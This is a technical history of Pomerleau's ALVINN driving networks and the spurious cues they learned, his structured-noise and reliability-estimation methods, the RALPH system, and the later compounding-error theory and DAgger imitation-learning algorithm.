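Pomerleau used faint paint for the centre marks in his water-trail test so they would not appear in the network's camera images and disturb its steering. The precaution was reasonable because ALVINN could learn from any feature whose position matched the steering direction. In these years he documented three networks that had learned to steer by the wrong feature. One used a smear his own software had drawn, another relied partly on a ditch, and the third used a patch of grass.

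### A smear drawn by the training software

The smear appeared in the shifted copies of the camera images, where the program had to fill in ground the camera had never recorded. For each missing point, the program's first version copied the brightness of the nearest recorded point. If a white line ran along the right side of the road, this copying stretched the line sideways from where it met the edge of the original image.

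A larger shift produced a longer smear and also required a sharper turn back. The length of the smear therefore predicted the correct steering direction, and the network learned to use it. But the images it received while driving came straight from the camera and contained no smears, so it drove poorly. Training on altered examples, now called data augmentation, was meant to teach the network to recover from errors, but it had also introduced a spurious cue.

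Lane lines and road edges usually run parallel to the road, and therefore to the van's heading, so Pomerleau's second version filled in missing points along that direction. For each one, the program followed a line parallel to the heading until it reached recorded ground, then copied the brightness from there. This made lane lines continue in their own direction instead of spreading sideways.

He trained one network with each version, using the same recordings of a two-lane road, and tested both on 100 other images. The average steering error was 3.5 units with the first version and 2.2 with the second, a reduction of 37 percent. One unit is the distance between neighbouring steering outputs. This was an open-loop test, so it did not show how well either network would recover from a real error. The second version's images were also more realistic, so some of the improvement may have come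 from that rather than from removing the cue.

### A ditch on one side of the road

Real roads also contained misleading cues. Pomerleau trained a network on a dirt road with a small but distinct ditch on the right. The network learned easily and drove well in the direction it had trained in. When he turned the vehicle around, it stayed on the road but swerved from one edge to the other.

He examined the hidden units and found that they detected the positions of both the road and the ditch. On the return journey the ditch was on the left, where there had been none in training. The road detectors were good enough to keep the vehicle on the road, but the ditch's unfamiliar position disturbed its steering. More testing in the original direction would not have exposed the problem, because the two kinds of detector agreed in that direction.

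The shifted copies could not have prevented this, because the ditch moved with the road in every copy and its position always matched the corrected steering direction. Pomerleau concluded that training had to cover the full range of situations the network would encounter, to keep it from relying on local coincidences. For this road, driving the other way for a few minutes might have been enough.

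### The patch of grass

Pomerleau studied the grass cue in the most detail. It appeared in a network he had trained on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The test vehicle was the Navlab II, which could reach 55 miles per hour, compared with 20 for the original Navlab. A person drove in the left lane, and the grass median filled the upper left corner of the image throughout the drive. The image also showed a yellow line along the left edge of the road and a dashed white line to the right of the lane.

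The grass looked very dark to the network because of the way the computer prepared the images. It calculated the value p of each pixel from the strengths of the red, green and blue signals, R, G and B, which ranged from 0 to 255:

p = B / 255 + B / (R + G + B)

The first term measures the amount of blue light, and the second measures blue's share of the total. In a shadow the first term falls, but the second rises because most of the light there comes from the blue sky. Their sum stays nearly the same, so most shadows disappear from the image. Asphalt is fairly blue and comes out bright, while grass and yellow paint reflect little blue light and come out dark.

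The dark patch of grass in the image was larger when the vehicle was too far left and needed to steer right, and smaller when it was too far right. The human driver rarely left the centre of the lane, so most examples of these errors were shifted copies of images, in which the size of the patch changed with the corrected steering. The network could therefore choose a good steering direction from one large, dark triangle without locating the thin lane lines.

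Pomerleau tested the network on 180 other images from the highway, 32 of which showed a bright guardrail where the grass had been. The average steering error on those 32 images was more than twice the average for the whole set, so it must have been at least two and a half times the average for the other 148. Pomerleau wrote that the vehicle would have left the road and crashed if the network had been steering there.

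He found the cause by drawing the weights from the image to each of the four hidden units. The weights from the upper corners were large, while the network made little use of the centre and bottom of the image. The upper right corner had become important because no passing cars had appeared there during training, which was similar to the reason for the upper left.

Pomerleau acknowledged that such pictures were open to interpretation, but the guardrail test and the network's behaviour on the road both supported this reading. The network drove for about four miles in light traffic on a stretch without guardrails. When other vehicles appeared, it often swerved slightly towards or away from them, depending on whether they were lighter or darker than the background. It then reached a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass, and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take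 over.

### Why random noise made the steering worse

A common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details was to add Gaussian noise to the training images, changing each pixel by a separate random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Similar noise had cut the error rate of Sietsma and Dow's network, which classified waves by frequency, from 17 to 0.5 percent on new waves.

Pomerleau trained several networks on the highway images with different amounts of noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.2, for inputs that normally ran from −1 to 1. All of these networks steered worse than the network trained without noise, and they had particular trouble with the guardrail images.

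The noise had hidden the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible. A network can reduce the effect of noise by averaging over many pixels, and a larger feature has more pixels to average. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 25 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.8 / √25 = 0.16, and the average over 100 pixels has one of 0.08. The lane lines were also fainter than the grass even without noise. The noise therefore made the network depend more on the grass, which was the less reliable feature because barriers and guardrails often replaced it.

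### Adding and removing whole objects

Pomerleau then imitated the changes that occur on a real road, where whole objects appear, disappear or change colour. He called this structured noise. Each time the network went through its training images, the program did the following:

1. It selected three out of every four images to alter. The rest stayed clean so that the network would still learn to handle ordinary images.
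2. In each selected image, it chose a starting pixel at random. Pixels near the two upper corners were more likely to be chosen, because irrelevant objects usually appear at the side of the road.
3. It found all the connected pixels around the starting pixel that had a similar brightness. If this region was about the size of a real feature, from a few tens to several hundred pixels, the program usually treated it as an object to change or remove. Otherwise it usually treated the region as background and added an object.
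4. To change an object, it gave the whole region a new random brightness. The dark grass could become bright, for example, or an object could disappear by matching its surroundings.
5. To add an object, it grew a new region around the starting pixel and filled it with a single random brightness.

The program used the network's own weights to choose the shape of a new object. It picked a hidden unit h at random and compared the weight w from the starting pixel s with the weights from other pixels. It included a pixel i in the object if

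α × |wᵢₕ − wₛₕ| + (1 − α) × |i − s| ≤ T

Here |i − s| is the distance between the two pixels, and T is a threshold that limits the object's size. If α is 0, the object is a circle around the starting pixel. If α is 1, the object includes every pixel with a similar weight, wherever it is. Pomerleau used random values of α between 0.1 and 0.3, which gave compact objects that partly followed the pattern of the weights.

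This had two advantages. The network had already learned that lane lines and road edges converge towards the horizon, so the new objects tended to point in that direction, as real guardrails and cars do. An object that covered similar weights also had a strong effect on the hidden unit, whereas the effects of positive and negative weights would have partly cancelled out.

Unlike the shifted copies, the structured noise changed objects in the scene without changing the correct steering direction, so the network learned which changes to ignore.

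A network trained with structured noise had a lower error on the 180 test images than the networks trained with Gaussian noise or no noise. Its error on the 32 guardrail images did not differ significantly from its average for the whole set. The weights from the upper corners were now small. The hidden units mainly detected the line on the left side of the lane and gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which was often missing or hidden by other cars.

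This network crossed the bridge that had ended the earlier run and drove 21.2 miles without human intervention. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), Pomerleau presented the artificial objects as a way to compensate for short training runs, since a network might encounter few or no passing cars in four minutes. Fourteen cars passed the vehicle during the long run without disturbing its steering. According to Pomerleau, the previous distance record was 12 miles, set by Dickmanns' group on a newly painted stretch of Autobahn closed to other traffic.

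The network's best run was 21.2 miles, and its other two were slightly over 10 miles each. Pomerleau gave only the four-mile figure for the network trained without noise, so these distances do not show that structured noise made the driving five times more reliable. The guardrail images are better evidence that the noise reduced the reliance on grass, since both networks steered from the same images.

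The long run ended when the road's width changed significantly. Structured noise had not prepared the network for this, because it changed the brightness of objects but not the geometry of the road. The method also depended on Pomerleau knowing which features were likely to be irrelevant. He acknowledged that objects could cause problems outside the corners too, for example when a car directly ahead hid the lane markings.

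In *Expectation-based selective attention for visual monitoring and control of a robot vehicle*, Baluja and Pomerleau (1997) later described a network that identified distractions by predicting what the next image should contain. The system used this prediction to strengthen the parts of the image that mattered for the task and weaken the others. Baluja pointed out that this suited road following, where lane markings appear in predictable places, but that a system for avoiding obstacles should emphasise the unexpected instead.

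### Why a few bridges would not have been enough

Pomerleau argued that a longer training drive that included some bridges would not have fixed the fault. Over many miles of highway, the size of the grass patch is a good guide to the correct steering direction. Back-propagation reduces the total error over all the images, so using the grass can lower that total even if the network makes a large mistake on every bridge.

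A calculation with invented driving errors shows how this works. The target for the network's output was a hill of activity, and Pomerleau gave its height at a distance of d units from the correct direction as e^(−d²/10). If the network produces a hill of the right shape but k units away from the correct place, the sum of the squared differences over all the outputs is approximately

E = 7.927 × (1 − e^(−k²/20))

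This gives 0.387 for a steering error of one unit, 1.437 for two units and 7.921 for twelve units. Beyond about ten units the two hills barely overlap, so a larger steering error adds almost nothing to E.

Suppose ten of 1,000 training images show bridges. One network ignores the grass and is wrong by two units on every image. A second network uses the grass and is wrong by one unit on ordinary images and by twelve on bridges.

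| | 990 ordinary images | 10 bridge images | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the grass | 1,423 | 14 | 1,437 |
| Uses the grass | 383 | 79 | 462 |

The network that uses the grass has less than a third of the total error, though it would probably crash on a bridge. With these numbers, bridges would have to make up about 14 percent of the images before a network that ignored the grass had the lower total. If training minimised the square of the steering error itself, which keeps growing as the mistake gets larger, bridges would only have to make up about 2 percent.

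The comparison leaves out a network that uses the grass where there is some and the lane lines on bridges. Such a network could have a lower total error than either of the others. A larger network might learn this, but Pomerleau's had only four hidden units, and ten images would provide little pressure to learn the exception. His argument shows that a few counterexamples may not remove a shortcut, although they might in a different network.

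He also considered giving the rare images more influence, either by training only on images where the network disagreed with the driver or by penalising large errors more heavily. But both methods would also have given more influence to the driver's mistakes. Neither could have helped if the training route contained no bridges, whereas structured noise could replace the grass with something bright in images of any road.

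Pomerleau could also have removed the connections from the unreliable parts of the image, but the position of those parts depended on the camera and the road, and he did not want to specify it in advance. With structured noise, the network could learn where the irrelevant features were.

### A reversible path and a road in snow

Pomerleau trained a network for about three minutes on the cycle path near the campus, and it could then drive the path in the opposite direction at up to 10 miles per hour. He took this as evidence that the network had learned general features of this type of road rather than details specific to one stretch. A network trained on the path in only one type of weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy) could also drive it in the other two.

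The path's surroundings may explain why. It ran through a grassy field and then through a wood, where there was only dirt beside the pavement, so the edge of the path changed during a single training run. The ditch beside the dirt road was always there. The changing edge gave the path images some of the variety that Pomerleau had to add artificially to the highway images.

A network could also steer well by a feature outside the road. Pomerleau once wanted the vehicle to drive beside a railway line, where the road was too poorly defined to follow. He turned the camera towards the rails, and after about four minutes of training the network could keep the vehicle parallel to them. Like the ditch and the grass, the rails were not part of the road, but they were a reliable guide because the task was to stay at a fixed distance from them.

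Snow caused a failure of a different kind. A network trained without snow could not drive when snow covered the ground beside the road, and a network trained in snow could not drive without it. The formula for preparing the images explains the problem. The following colour values are invented, but they show how the contrast reverses:

| Surface | R, G, B | Pixel value p |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 70, 110, 40 | 0.34 |
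| Asphalt | 100, 105, 115 | 0.81 |
| Snow | 230, 235, 250 | 1.33 |

The road is lighter than the grass but darker than the snow. A network that had learned to look for a bright road on a dark background could therefore fail in snow, even if it relied entirely on the road. This was distribution shift, but it did not require a spurious cue. On the highway bridge, by contrast, the lane lines still looked much the same, so a network that used them could continue driving.

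Pomerleau's earlier networks had managed in snow because his artificial images included both light and dark roads. He could also train a single network on real images of both if he collected them all beforehand. Randomly inverting image brightness during live training would also have worked. But learning to handle both kinds of contrast took much longer, and the contrast rarely reversed, so he preferred to train separate networks for different conditions.

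### The story of the tank detector

A much more famous example of shortcut learning probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the original photographs, including some the researchers had kept out of training, but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographer had taken all the pictures of tanks in one kind of weather and all the pictures of empty woods in another.

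*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, found no first-hand source for it. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were in sunshine or under clouds, and in some the network detects the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. The supposed date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published a version in 1992, the year of Pomerleau's thesis, and called it a "legend". Jeff Kaufman's separate search, described in *Detecting Tanks*, turned up a widely used data set that seemed to fit, but he ruled it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

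Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no embarrassing failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on tank detection at about that time and suggesting that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, people may have repeated his suggestion until it became a story about a real event. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

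Pomerleau, who built the ALVINN networks, reported these cases himself. In the grass case, he gave the number of test images, identified the weights responsible, changed the training and tested the new network on the same highway. His results are also less clear-cut than the popular account. The ditch network, for instance, had learned to detect the road as well as the ditch, and never left the road.

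The essay treats this kind of failure as a real but exaggerated danger. It argues that a modern image classifier would be unlikely to learn overall brightness, partly because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images. That is reasonable for brightness, but the ALVINN experiments show that altering images does not always remove shortcuts. Gaussian noise strengthened the network's reliance on grass, and the first method of shifting images created the smear.

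The essay also includes a documented case from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose project trained a classifier to recognise 54 kinds of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it used showed that it was recognising the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even when there is no obvious reason to do so.

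## 1992–1996: Recognising unfamiliar roads, and the move away from the network

A network trained on one type of road often steered the van off another, so once Pomerleau had separate networks for different conditions, he needed a way to choose between them. He, Jay Gowdy and Charles Thorpe first used a map and a set of rules.

A person drove the route once while the computer recorded the road's position every metre and the laser scanner picked up landmarks such as mailboxes. Someone then drew lines on the map that triggered instructions when the van crossed them. For example, one instruction switched control from the one-lane network to the two-lane network where a one-lane road widened. Under another rule, the van followed a network trained to avoid obstacles when that network's output was a sharp turn and ignored it when the output was "straight ahead".

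With these rules, the van drove half a mile through a suburb from one house to another, crossing three junctions, swerving around parked cars and stopping a metre from its destination. But the rules covered only changes marked on the map, so they did not cover camera failures, because nobody could mark where those would happen.

Other researchers had trained an extra gating network to set how much influence each specialist had. Pomerleau objected that adding a specialist could require retraining on examples from every type of road. A gating network also compared the specialists only with each other, so if none of them suited the road, it would still blend their outputs into a steering direction. He wanted to measure each specialist's reliability separately.

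### The shape of the output

Pomerleau's first measure, Output Appearance Reliability Estimation (OARE), treated a misshapen hill of activity in the output units as a sign of trouble. For each image, the program found the ideal hill that best fitted the network's output and then calculated

E = Σ (nᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here nᵢ is the total input to output unit i before the S-shaped squashing curve, and mᵢ is the total input that would have produced the ideal hill. The calculation doesn't need the correct answer, so it could run while the network was steering.

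Pomerleau used the totals from before the squashing curve because the curve obscures the first sign of trouble, the loss of the hill's peak. The curve in these networks kept outputs between −1 and 1 and was almost flat near both ends. If one unit outputs 0.95 when the ideal is 0.99, and another outputs 0.50 when the ideal is 0.54, both differences are 0.04. Before squashing, the differences are about 0.81 and 0.05, so the first unit adds roughly 220 times as much to E. Using the unsquashed totals raised the correlation between E and the steering error by 0.1 to 0.2.

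To test the measure, a person drove while the computer recorded the person's steering and the network's output. Over several types of road, the average correlation between E and the network's steering error was 0.82. The correlation was only about 0.3 with one active unit per direction, the scheme he had rejected in favour of the hill. Small features get large weights in such a network, and a single one can produce a clean-looking output. These tests used views from a person's path, so they did not show how well the measure worked in positions that a car would reach only through the network's own mistakes.

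At a fork, the network's output had two hills, which no single ideal hill could fit, so E rose sharply. Pomerleau used this jump to detect junctions. A rough map could then supply an instruction such as "turn right", and the van followed the right-hand hill. It completed a 400-metre course with three junctions this way, without the swinging between branches he had seen in 1988.

The measure also detected when a network was on the wrong type of road. On a two-lane road, the one-lane network produced a single hill on the left, but without the usual sharp peak. The two-lane network had the opposite problem on one-lane roads. The van could therefore select whichever network had the lower E. When the camera signal failed on a one-lane road, the van switched smoothly to a network that used the laser scanner.

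Similar measures had failed elsewhere. Linden and Kindermann had found that networks for reading handwritten digits often confidently classified random patterns as a particular digit. Pomerleau argued that a few pixels can separate a 5 from a 6, whereas many road features must agree to produce a well-formed hill. But a network that has learned a shortcut may not need many features to agree. The highway network that steered by grass gave large weights to one part of the image, so a single misleading object there might have produced a confident wrong answer.

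Pomerleau looked for another measure after OARE failed to flag a gap in a painted line. He had trained a network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lines, then given it an image in which a large section of the right-hand line was missing. The network chose to steer straight ahead, which was reasonable, but the gap might have been an exit the van was supposed to take. OARE detected nothing unusual because the hill of activation in the network's output was slightly closer to the ideal than on a normal image.

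### Redrawing the road from the hidden units

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, which Pomerleau presented in 1992, described a measure based on the input instead. A few hidden units cannot store all the details of a 960-pixel image, so they learn to represent features that were common in training, such as the positions of the road edges. An image redrawn from their values matches the camera's image fairly well on a familiar road but differs from it on an unfamiliar one.

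Pomerleau tried three ways of redrawing the image. He first adjusted an image until it would produce an ideal output. But many roads call for the same steering direction, so the result showed several roads on top of each other. He then ran the hidden units' values backwards through the weights connecting the image to those units. On one stretch of road, the error in the redrawn image correlated with the steering error at 0.76, compared with 0.87 for OARE.

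The version he preferred had 960 extra output units, one for each pixel. He trained the network to reproduce its input image as well as the steering direction, which roughly doubled the number of weights. Training still took only about three minutes. The program compared the camera image I with the redrawn image R by calculating their correlation:

ρ = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

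Here σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two images. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, which is zero for a perfect match and is unaffected by a uniform difference in brightness or contrast between the images.

On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error correlated with the steering error at 0.92, compared with 0.90 for OARE on the same network, so the new measure was barely better at predicting mistakes there. Its advantage was in cases like the broken line, where the redrawn image filled in the missing section and subtracting it from the real image showed where the gap was. Pomerleau suggested that a program with a map could use this to recognise an exit, but he had not yet built one.

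Pomerleau ran several specialist networks at once and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. If every network had a high error, none suited the road and someone needed to train a new one. The van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

A network can steer correctly even when an image is unfamiliar. When Pomerleau tested the method that reconstructed the input image from the hidden units, the reconstruction error rose on a left bend sharper than most in the training data, although the network steered correctly. He expected this method to underestimate a network's reliability when the unfamiliar features were irrelevant to steering, and OARE to overestimate it on unfamiliar roads, so he suggested combining them. He also worried that storing irrelevant details would leave the hidden units less capacity for steering, but his tests showed no such effect.

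Reconstruction might have given a warning on the highway bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass, because hidden units trained on grass would probably have drawn grass in place of the barrier. But a warning would not have provided a steering direction, so a person would still have had to take over unless another specialist network suited the bridge.

### Why Pomerleau dropped ALVINN

In April 1994, Pomerleau was still defending the network. Geoff Towell, reviewing the book based on Pomerleau's thesis, had criticised the limited testing. In *A Reply to Towell's Book Review of Neural Network Perception* (1995), Pomerleau agreed that there was limited evidence that the network could cope with changes in light and weather. He added newer evidence from Martin Marietta, which he called "still anecdotal". Staff there had trained one network for a marked two-lane road and another for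 a dirt road, and had used both almost daily for nearly two months without retraining.

Within about a year he had replaced ALVINN, for reasons he explained in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent he applied for in July 1995. He still considered ALVINN's ability to use any available feature, including oil spots and ruts in snow, a distinct advantage. But the network typically needed retraining when the road changed appearance. This took about two minutes, which he considered too long at 55 miles per hour, a speed at which a vehicle covers 1.8 miles in that time. The Martin Marietta result is consistent with this, because those networks had been trained for the roads they drove on, while a long journey keeps bringing new surfaces.

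A patent has to present older systems as inadequate, but a colleague's recollection supports this explanation. Todd Jochem, a doctoral student at the time, recalled in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that by late 1994 Pomerleau had pushed ALVINN about as far as it could go. He wrote that training speed and performance kept it from driving well on all roads in all weather and light. Pomerleau then had an idea for a different system while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains with Thorpe, and abandoned ALVINN immediately. Neither the patent nor Jochem's account mentions shortcuts such as the grass as a reason.

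### RALPH's three steps

Pomerleau built the new system, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), between January and about April 1995. ALVINN had learned a direct mapping from the image to a steering direction. RALPH instead calculated the road's curvature and the vehicle's position in the lane, using three steps that Pomerleau had designed:

1. **View from above.** The program selected a part of the camera image that covered the same width of ground at its far edge as at its near edge. It averaged blocks of pixels to produce a view from above, typically 32 pixels wide and 30 high. On a straight road, the lane lines in this view were parallel instead of converging towards the horizon.
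2. **Curvature.** The program tried nine possible curves, usually the best one from the previous image and four on either side of it. For each curve, it moved every row of pixels sideways by the amount needed to straighten a road of that shape. It then added up the brightness in each column and found the differences between neighbouring columns. The sum of the five largest differences was the score, and the curve with the highest score won.
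3. **Position.** The column totals for the winning curve formed a profile of the road. The program compared this with a template, a profile recorded with the vehicle in the centre of its lane. It moved the profile sideways, one centimetre at a time, until the two matched best. The distance moved was the vehicle's distance from the centre.

Suppose a bright line one pixel wide runs through all 30 rows of an otherwise dark image, and each of its pixels has a brightness of 1. The correct curve puts the whole line in one column, with a total of 30. That total differs by 30 from the column on each side, so the score is 60. If a wrong curve spreads the line evenly over ten neighbouring columns, each has a total of 3 and the score is only 6.

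The program could adapt without retraining by changing its template. While the match was good, each update kept 99 percent of the old template and added 1 percent of the current profile, which allowed for gradual changes in light. The program also kept a second template from the top of the image, which showed the road further ahead, and there it typically gave the new profile a weight of 25 percent. After ten updates, only about 6 percent of the old appearance remained in the second template, compared with 90 percent in the first. If the vehicle drove into deep shadow and the match suddenly became poor, the program could switch to a template it had prepared before reaching the shadow.

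### The drive across America

On 23 July 1995, Pomerleau and Jochem set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in the Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan with a single computer, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). One purpose of the trip was to collect data on many kinds of road, and the route also tested RALPH on surfaces other than freshly painted highway. *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues, 1995) includes pictures of worn markings, wet pavement and California freeways with reflectors instead of painted lines.

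Pomerleau and Jochem credited RALPH with this drive in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (1996). The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* page also names RALPH and adds that the researchers operated the throttle and brake. Popular accounts sometimes credit ALVINN instead. For example, the web page *The Neural Network That Drove Across America* describes the van as equipped with ALVINN.

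The two men had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, when the sun was low, and in some shadows. The 98 percent figure measures distance and does not show how often they took over. If each takeover had lasted a mile, there would have been 50, or one every 57 miles. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 21.2 miles that ALVINN had driven on a highway without intervention. Jochem recalled that RALPH quickly equalled ALVINN on local roads, but ALVINN never drove the cross-country route.

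### What the designed steps gained and gave up

RALPH could correct its position without examples of recovery. If the vehicle drifted 40 centimetres to one side, the third step measured the distance and a steering rule could bring it back. ALVINN had needed 14 altered copies of every camera image to learn this. RALPH also had far less to learn about a new road, because a template contained about 32 numbers, while the 1990 network had 4,950 weights. If the steering was wrong, an engineer could check whether the error came from the curvature or the position measurement.

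In return, Pomerleau had to assume that useful features ran parallel to the road, as many kinds of features do. In 1997 RALPH was the vision system on all five vehicles in a demonstration in San Diego, where the highway had raised dots instead of painted lines. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, wrote that it could also follow pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder. But fresh asphalt without markings might have no clear stripes, and at a fork the lines run in two directions. The score from the second step could at least reveal a lack of road features, which gave RALPH a measure of its own reliability.

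RALPH's design still left some spurious cues. Carnegie Mellon University lists the position of the car ahead among the features the system used to find the centre of the lane. That car is usually a good guide, but it could be misleading when it takes an exit.

ALVINN had also learned tasks that RALPH's steps were unsuited to, such as steering around trees with a laser scanner. Pomerleau would have had to design a new method for RALPH to do them. But RALPH's narrower abilities were enough for a commercial product, and he and Jochem founded AssistWare Technology to sell a version that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they were leaving their lane.

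## 2010–2011: The theory of compounding errors and the DAgger algorithm

Pomerleau treated compounding error as a practical problem and trained his network on altered views so that it could learn to steer back on course. Fifteen years after he moved on to RALPH, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, at the same university, proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the performance gap between a behaviour-cloned policy and the expert it imitates can grow with the square of the task's length. The next year, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that lets the learner act, has an expert label the situations it reaches, and retrains it on all the data collected so far.

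### How one error can spoil the rest of the drive

Suppose a task consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 (no harm) and 1. In the situations the expert reaches, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε. If each error affected only its own step, errors would add at most εT to the expected total cost. But a steering error can take the car into situations the training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case the policy then does badly at every remaining step.

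The probability that the policy gets through t steps without an error is (1 − ε)^t. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^t ≤ εt

If every step costs 1 from the first error onwards, the expected cost is the sum of these probabilities over all T steps:

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≤ ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1) / 2

This bound grows roughly with the square of T, because a task twice as long gives the system twice as many chances to make its first error, and that error spoils about twice as many remaining steps.

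With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the exact sum is about 37 and the simple bound is 50.5. If errors did not compound, the total would be only 1. The bound is too high because εt overstates the chance of an error once that chance is large. The total also stops growing quadratically in long tasks, because it can never exceed T.

The theorem itself has a slightly larger bound. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

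J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The difference arises because ε is an average over the whole task, and the errors may be spread unevenly. If they all fall on the first step, the policy goes wrong there with probability εT and then incurs a cost at all T steps, so the expected cost is T²ε. Ross and Bagnell found an example whose cost grows at this rate, so ε alone cannot give a better general guarantee. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, later re-examined how the cost depends on the length of the task.

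Kääriäinen had already found quadratic growth in 2006, in a program that predicted a sequence one item at a time. In training, the program received the correct previous item, but in use it received its own previous output. ALVINN's road-brightness unit worked the same way. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes applies to a case with two possible outputs, in which an error persists until another error cancels it. With ε = 0.01 and 100 items, it gives about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors did not persist.

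### What recovery changes

The calculation above assumed that the policy never gets back on course. Suppose instead that, once it has gone wrong, it has a one-in-five chance at each step of returning to situations the expert reached. Each excursion then lasts five steps on average. With ε = 0.01, the expected costs are as follows:

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that do not compound | 1 | 2 |
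| Recovery after five steps on average | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| No recovery | 37 | 114 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the cost if the learner can recover from its mistakes and triples it if the learner can't. With a much smaller ε, the cost without recovery would quadruple.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by its own actions. Then

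J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof starts with the expert acting at every step and hands the steps over to the policy one at a time. At each of these steps, the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost. After all T steps have been handed over, the cost has risen by at most uTε. If u is 5 and ε is 0.01, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 5. If nobody can recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

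On a road, a good driver who finds the car half a metre off centre can usually bring it back within a few seconds, so u is small. The difficulty is keeping ε small, because it is now measured on the states the policy itself reaches. A policy trained on a careful driver's recordings may have a low error rate in the middle of the lane and a high one half a metre to the side. Recovery examples reduce the error rate in the places where the policy's own mistakes take it.

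Driving has no natural last step, so it may be unclear what T should be. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggested thinking of T as the time over which one mistake can still have effects, rather than the number of decisions in a trip.

### The DAgger algorithm

The 2010 paper had already proposed two ways to train a policy in the situations it would reach. Forward training learns a separate policy for each step, in order, from what the expert does in the situations that the earlier policies produce. An hour of driving at ten decisions a second would require 36,000 policies. The other method, SMILe, starts with the expert in control and gradually hands over to a random mixture of learned policies. Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in the mixture are worse than others, which can make the driving unstable.

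DAgger produces a single policy, as follows:

1. The expert performs the task while the computer records each situation and the expert's action.
2. The computer trains a policy on these examples.
3. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it reaches.
4. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The computer stores this answer but does not carry it out.
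5. The computer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for N rounds, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in a separate test.

If the first policy drifts to the left, the second round adds views from the left of the lane, each paired with a turn to the right. If the next policy overcorrects, the third round adds views from the right. The old examples stay in the training set, so each new policy still learns to drive in the middle of the lane.

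Early policies can be so bad that they fill the data with situations a competent policy would never reach. DAgger therefore lets the expert control a fraction β of the steps, chosen at random, during data collection. This fraction starts at 1 and falls towards zero over the rounds. In the simplest version, it drops to zero after the first round.

### No-regret learning and the guarantee

The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and only then discovers its loss, a number that measures how badly it did. If πᵢ is the policy chosen in round i and ℓᵢ is that round's loss, the average regret after N rounds is

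(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

The left-hand term is the average loss of the policies the algorithm used, and the right-hand term is the average loss of the best single policy, chosen afterwards using all the data. If the averages are 0.08 and 0.05, the regret is 0.03. An algorithm is no-regret if the regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

DAgger always trains the policy that best fits all the data so far. This rule is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has such a loss.

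In DAgger, ℓᵢ measures disagreement with the expert in the situations that πᵢ reached. The left-hand term is therefore the average error of the policies on their own situations, which is the kind of error that matters in the recovery bound. Call the right-hand term ε_N. As the regret approaches zero, the average error of the policies can be no higher than about ε_N, and at least one policy must be as good as the average. For that policy, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT,

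J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is bounded and strongly convex, and is at least as large as the probability of disagreeing with the expert.
- The expert's share of control falls quickly enough over the rounds.
- The learner makes unlimited runs in each round. If it makes only a few, the theorem needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of uT, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.
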